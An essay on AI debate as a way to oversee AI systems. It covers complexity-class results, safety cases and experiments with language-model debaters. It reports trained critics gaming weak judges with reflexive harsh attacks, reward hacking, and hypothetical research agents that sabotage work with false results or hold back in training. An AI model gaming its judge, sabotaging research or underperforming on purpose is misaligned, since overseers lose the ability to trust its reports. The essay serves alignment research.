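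Guan and Hou's 2026 symposium paper, *When Debate Fails*, wrongly credits the 2018 paper with proving that debate "between polynomial-time agents" reaches PSPACE under perfect play. The 2018 proof does assume perfect play, but it doesn't limit the debaters to polynomial time. If polynomial-time debaters could play perfectly in all these debates, anyone could run both debaters and the judge in polynomial time and read off the answer. P would then equal PSPACE, which most theorists believe is false. Guan and Hou also write that the original protocol lets the judge choose which subclaims to examine, but in the original prime-counting debate Bob makes that choice, and the proof depends on his making it well.

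The abstract of *Debate is efficient with your time*, which reduces how much of a debate the judge has to read, omits the assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It calls PSPACE/poly the class of problems "which debate can efficiently decide". "Efficiently" describes the judge and the length of the debate here, but a reader could easily take it to include the debaters, who may need exponential time. In the introduction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues do say that debate decides PSPACE "with unbounded debaters", and they define their debaters as all-powerful. The introduction also says that recent work extends "similar guarantees" to bounded debaters, though those guarantees cover far fewer problems.

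### Ranking alignment proposals by complexity class

The PSPACE theorem also suggested a way to compare debate with other proposals for supervising AI systems. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) asked which complexity class each proposal accesses if training works perfectly. In his model, the human H can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, the AI model M can be arbitrarily powerful, and H may consult M during training. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which every optimal M solves the problem.

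The definition doesn't cover a model that is good but not optimal. Hubinger makes this explicit by describing H as trusting M's answers on the condition that H knows M is optimal. He also points out that H may be unable to verify an answer, even though an optimal M's answer is certain to be correct.

He compared debate with four other approaches:

- **Imitation learning.** M learns to answer as H would.
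- **Amplification.** M learns to answer as H would if H could put subquestions to M. In one version H and M exchange ordinary text, and in another the text may contain pointers, which are short references to other texts of any length. A further variant trains M on H's approval instead of by imitation.
- **Recursive reward modelling.** H uses AI help to evaluate behaviour, a reward model learns from H's evaluations, and an agent trains on that reward.
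- **Market making.** M predicts what H will conclude, while a second model looks for arguments that would change M's prediction. Training aims for a prediction that no argument can shift.

| Class | Proposals that Hubinger placed there |
|---|---|
| P | Imitation learning |
| PSPACE | Debate, amplification with plain text, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| EXP | Market making |
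| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R (every problem that some algorithm always settles eventually) | Amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

The proof for amplification relies heavily on M being optimal. Suppose H wants to know whether an algorithm that runs for 10³⁰ steps will accept its input. Given a configuration of the algorithm, H works out the next one, asks M about it, and repeats M's answer. If the algorithm has halted, H reports the result directly. An optimal M gives the same answers as H, so the correct result passes back from the last configuration to the first.

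Suppose that M follows this procedure everywhere except at one configuration near the end, where it outputs "reject" instead of "accept". M's answers are then wrong for every earlier configuration, including the first, so it gets the original question wrong. M has departed from H's procedure on only one question in 10³⁰, and no training set is likely to contain that question.

Pointers remove the limit on memory because they let H handle a configuration of any size by following references to the few symbols near the current position. The same procedure works for any algorithm that eventually halts, so a person who can solve only problems in P appears to supervise a system that can solve any problem a computer can.

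The table gives only lower bounds, and a commenter soon improved one by proving that amplification with plain text reaches at least EXP. In the proof, H asks what one memory cell contains at one moment instead of passing on a whole configuration. H works out the answer from a few such questions about the moment before. If the algorithm uses 2¹⁰⁰ cells for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, naming a cell and a moment takes only 200 bits. Hubinger agreed that he had understated amplification and said he already had a similar proof.

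Amplification thus rose above plain debate in the ranking, although neither proposal had changed. The model doesn't count M's work, so a chain of 10³⁰ questions to M takes H only one step, whereas a debate must have polynomial length. The ranking therefore partly compares how much unlimited computation each definition allows.

In *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his Effective Altruism Forum contributions, Irving partly defends this kind of comparison. He says a proposal that reaches a higher complexity class should, all else being equal, give people more help in noticing problems with an AI system. But he thinks R is unlikely to be the right class for market making once practical obstacles, such as limited human data, are taken into account. He describes this as an intuition and says he has no formal model for it.

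### Do arguments about equilibria apply to real machines?

A commenter under Hubinger's post objected that results of this kind can't establish the safety of anything people could build:

1. Physical machines can't solve problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate and the other recursive proposals would solve problems outside P.
3. So no physical machine can play the equilibrium strategies.
4. The existing safety arguments are about those strategies, so they don't establish the safety of the systems that training would actually produce.

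The commenter noted that this assumes P ≠ PSPACE. They also found it odd that H counts as a polynomial-time algorithm in Hubinger's proofs only because it can consult M in almost no time, even though M would have to solve problems outside P.

One reply was that P stands for "problems people can solve" and shouldn't be taken literally. On that reading, the premise about machines becomes the claim that AI systems can solve only problems that people can solve, which is much less plausible. The commenter answered that Hubinger's post defines its terms literally. Hubinger said he had assumed what he needed for the proofs, and that the proofs could reasonably be read as "something like analogies" for how powerful the proposals are in theory.

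Taken literally, the premise is also false. A laptop can run an exponential-time algorithm on a small enough question, such as finding optimal play in the debate about primes up to 16. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the length of the question, but a person or machine can do only a fixed amount of work. One participant said they could solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, though the general problem is NP-complete, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, though multiplication is in P. Another commenter observed that a program printing a stored proof of Fermat's last theorem runs in constant time, however hard the proof was to find.

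The objection still holds if the premise is about how much compute optimal play takes. However much compute a developer has, some debates are too large to play optimally with it, such as the one about the primes up to 2²⁰⁰. In those debates, the PSPACE theorem doesn't show that the winner is right. Playing well can still take little compute on some large questions, as it does for an honest debater in doubly-efficient debate. But the developer then needs the theorem about those questions, because the PSPACE theorem doesn't help.

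Another participant accepted that trained models won't be optimal but still wanted to know what would happen if they were. They compared the theorems to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm reaches the best policy when it has unlimited data and computing power. Those proofs don't strictly apply to real training either, but the participant trusted an algorithm more if it had one.

The comparison overstates the case for debate. A convergence proof shows that training approaches the optimum as resources grow, whereas the PSPACE theorem only describes the optimum. Getting closer to the optimum also doesn't always help, because a Bob with a 1% chance of error in each of 100 rounds still loses most of the debates he should win.

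Hubinger agreed with the gist of the objection, that arguments about equilibrium behaviour don't necessarily carry over to real models. He didn't think this counted against the proposals, since it only meant that someone had to find guarantees that hold away from equilibrium. The theorems about bounded debaters since 2023 are attempts to do this, and they require extra conditions.

One participant also distinguished the debate proof from most of Hubinger's, which simulate a computer step by step, something nobody expects a trained system to do. The debate proof narrows a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also how people hope debate will encourage honesty in practice. This gives the PSPACE theorem some relevance that its place in the ranking doesn't reflect, though the narrowing still works only if Bob can tell which half is false.

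### What the results are useful for

The PSPACE theorem removes one possible reason for thinking that debate could never work. It shows that a weak judge can choose reliably between two much stronger debaters, because a liar loses when the judge is suitable and the opponent is strong enough. The judge's weakness alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a strong liar can construct a case the judge can't fault.

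Theorems about optimal play can also be evidence against a protocol. In Kovařík and Carey's model, where debaters can only reveal facts, perfect debaters can leave the judge assigning a 3% probability to a true claim. More training wouldn't help, because it would bring the debaters closer to that result. A developer who knows this can change the rules before running any experiments.

A protocol doesn't strictly need to pass this test, however. The single-prover protocol that uses a hash fails against an unbounded prover, but no such prover exists. Judging protocols only by optimal play would therefore rule out some good ones that are sound against every machine anyone will build.

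The results are most useful for comparing debate rules and finding the assumptions behind them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* presents its models as a way to reason productively about different designs for debate protocols. Specifying exactly what Bob must be able to do let researchers ask whether he could do it. This led from the original game to stability, a condition on arguments that a developer could in principle look for in a particular field.

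Irving points out that the usual model has a deterministic judge, who never errs by chance, so the model can't distinguish a protocol that encourages a losing debater to gamble on a lie from one that discourages it. He suggests that games with more than two players might reduce the gambling, but testing this in theory would require a different model of the judge.

### What a developer would have to add

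A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. In their sketch, the developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The case rests on four claims, and the theorems support only part of the argument.

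| Claim in the safety case | What the theorems contribute | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Nothing, because the theorems assume it | Evidence that training explored enough strategies, and that the agent didn't hold back |
| Being good at the game makes the agent mostly honest | A proof for a suitable protocol | Good enough human input, and arguments without flaws that neither debater can find |
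| The agent stays about as honest after deployment | Nothing | Continued training while the agent is in use |
| The agent's work can tolerate some errors | At best, a limit on how often answers are wrong | A setting in which a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster |

In practice, the exploration premise replaces the assumption of optimal play. Suppose the agent could win 60% of its debates with a certain kind of lie, but never tries that lie in training. Its training record would look the same as if the lie didn't work. So the developer needs a reason other than a high average score to think that training would have found the lie.

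The premise about human input can fail even if the debater plays perfectly, because a perfect debater looks for the judge's mistakes. Better training makes this premise harder to satisfy, so a developer can't check it once with weak debaters and assume it will hold for strong ones.

The claims also depend on one another. Continued training keeps the agent honest only if the debates still expose its lies when it moves on to harder research. If obfuscated arguments are common in those debates, more training could reinforce dishonest answers. A proof about optimal play is therefore a small part of the case, and most of the remaining evidence has to come from experiments.

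### Experiments that came closest to optimal play

The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues is still unusual because the debaters searched ahead instead of learning to play. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the judge saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. In both cases, the share of wrong verdicts fell by a factor of roughly three and a half.

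This tests approximately optimal play against a fixed, imperfect judge. The liar still won on 11.1% of the images when the judge saw six pixels and 14.8% when it saw four. The honest debater may have lost some of these because the search wasn't exhaustive and missed a winning choice of pixels. In others, there may have been no choice of pixels that would have convinced the judge.

In a toy problem where debaters reveal four pixels of a digit, an exhaustive search could show how much of the error came from imperfect play. A digit image has about 150 inked pixels, which gives around 20 million possible sets of four. If the judge ignores the order in which the pixels appear, a computer could evaluate every set and work backward to the exact value of the game. Debates in language cannot be searched this way because there are too many possible sentences.

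Irving and colleagues also drew confidence from Go, which they describe as a debate judged by the rules of the game. A novice who can't evaluate the moves can still count the score at the end. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level through self-play, so self-play can produce very strong debaters when the judge makes no errors.

Very strong play can still be far from optimal, though. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained opponents specifically against KataGo, a Go program that also learned by self-play. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness. A program that plays a copy of itself wins about half the time, so switching to one of these opponents' strategies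 raises the chance of winning by around 47 percentage points. KataGo playing itself was therefore an approximate equilibrium only with an ε of at least about 0.47.

That is the most direct evidence against relying on self-play for the missing premise, and it comes from a game that, unlike debate in ordinary language, has perfect rules and an infallible judge.

Barnes and colleagues tested something similar by hand in their 2019 physics debates. People acted as the debaters and looked for ways to win with a false answer. When they found one, the researchers changed the rules. Because the debaters were searching for good replies to honest play, the results bear on optimal play more than an average score would. A dishonest strategy that keeps working shows that people can't find a reply for the honest debater, though one may exist. If the players stop finding new dishonest strategies, the rules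 may be sound, or the players may have run out of ideas.

### Experiments with language models in 2024

Later studies mostly measured how often a judge picks the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. Only the debaters could read the story, and they could quote from it. Language model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debaters. Accuracy also rose when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

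This is good evidence that debate can help a judge who lacks information, but weaker evidence about the theorem's case, where the judge lacks computing power. When a debater can quote the right passage from a hidden story, neither debater needs to search an enormous tree of arguments.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, adding tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. They also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, the comparison with a judge answering alone gave mixed results, even though those tasks are closer to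 the theorem's setting.

In both studies, the researchers used existing models without training them on the debate game, so they measured average accuracy against the arguments those models happened to make. When human judges are right 88% of the time, the other 12% could be cases where no winning reply existed or cases where the honest debater missed one, and optimal play would eliminate only the second kind.

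Of the empirical findings, the improvement with more persuasive debaters best supports extrapolating towards the theorem, because optimal play is the limit of getting better at winning. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than earlier studies had found. The trend could still reverse if better debaters exploit mistakes in the judge's beliefs that weaker ones may miss. For example, if the judge believes 9 is prime, a dishonest debater skilled enough to notice would use that mistake in every debate.

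Arnesen and colleagues (2024) were the first of these three groups to train the debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They again used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Training models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain, which suggests that the opponent mattered. The experiment tested whether competitive training raises average accuracy, but it didn't measure how far the trained debaters were from the best possible reply.

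### Reinforcement learning on debate games

Guan and Hou tried to train a language model on prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Alice splits up a claim and Bob assigns probabilities to the parts. They used two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and questions about long stories. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged in place of a human, by majority vote over several checks.

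To follow the theorem's order of play, they updated Bob in every iteration and Alice in every fifth. Bob learned to reduce his Brier score, which is the squared difference between his stated probability and 1 for a true claim or 0 for a false one. If he gives a false claim a probability of 80%, his score is 0.64. Alice was rewarded for exposing Bob's errors and for decompositions that led to correct answers.

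Guan and Hou report that the method consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or stopped giving useful information. They conclude that incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium don't necessarily lead training to that equilibrium, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure.

The general conclusion is right, but the paper relies too heavily on the experiment to support it. Training lasted at most 100 iterations, so Alice received at most 20 updates. In a comparison run without training, the models sometimes scored a perfect 0 because Bob had failed to give a valid probability, which left nothing to score. A model that has trouble following the rules is a poor test of how well the rules work, and testing one small model can't show that larger ones would fail the same way.

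The experiment's game also differs from the one in the theorem. In the experiment, Bob is a trusted party rewarded for accuracy, whereas the theorem has to allow for a Bob who misleads Alice on purpose. Bob also trained on truth labels for intermediate subclaims, although the protocol is designed so that a person judges only the last one. Unlike most debate experiments, this one tests whether training finds good strategies, but it does so with a modified game and very little training.

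Another group of researchers had more success with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on competition mathematics. One copy of the model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to accept it. The group compared this with two simpler methods: rewarding the proposer directly for correct answers, and rewarding it for persuading the judge without a critic. With the weak judge, the debate-trained proposer's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by the two simpler methods.

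At the same time, the weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because of how the critic argued. After about 50 training steps in the longer version of the debate, the critic had learned to attack every proposal, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it called a solution correct in its first reply and then denounced it in its last, when the proposer could no longer respond.

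The proposer could still learn from such a judge. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. A correct solution is then five times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so training still favours accuracy. This might satisfy a user who wants only the proposal, but not one who relies on the judge's verdict, because the judge would reject nine out of ten correct solutions.

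These runs again measure average accuracy, and the published curves come from a single random seed. The researchers also acknowledge that they tuned the prompts for debate more carefully than those for the method without a critic. But the critic's behaviour is relevant to optimal play, because always attacking is a sensible strategy for a player rewarded only for rejection, and it becomes more effective when that player has the last word. Better training would probably have strengthened this tendency to attack.

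Word limits prevented this kind of exploitation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. For the mathematics debates, the researchers suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would make the game robust or only lead the critic to exploit it in a subtler way.
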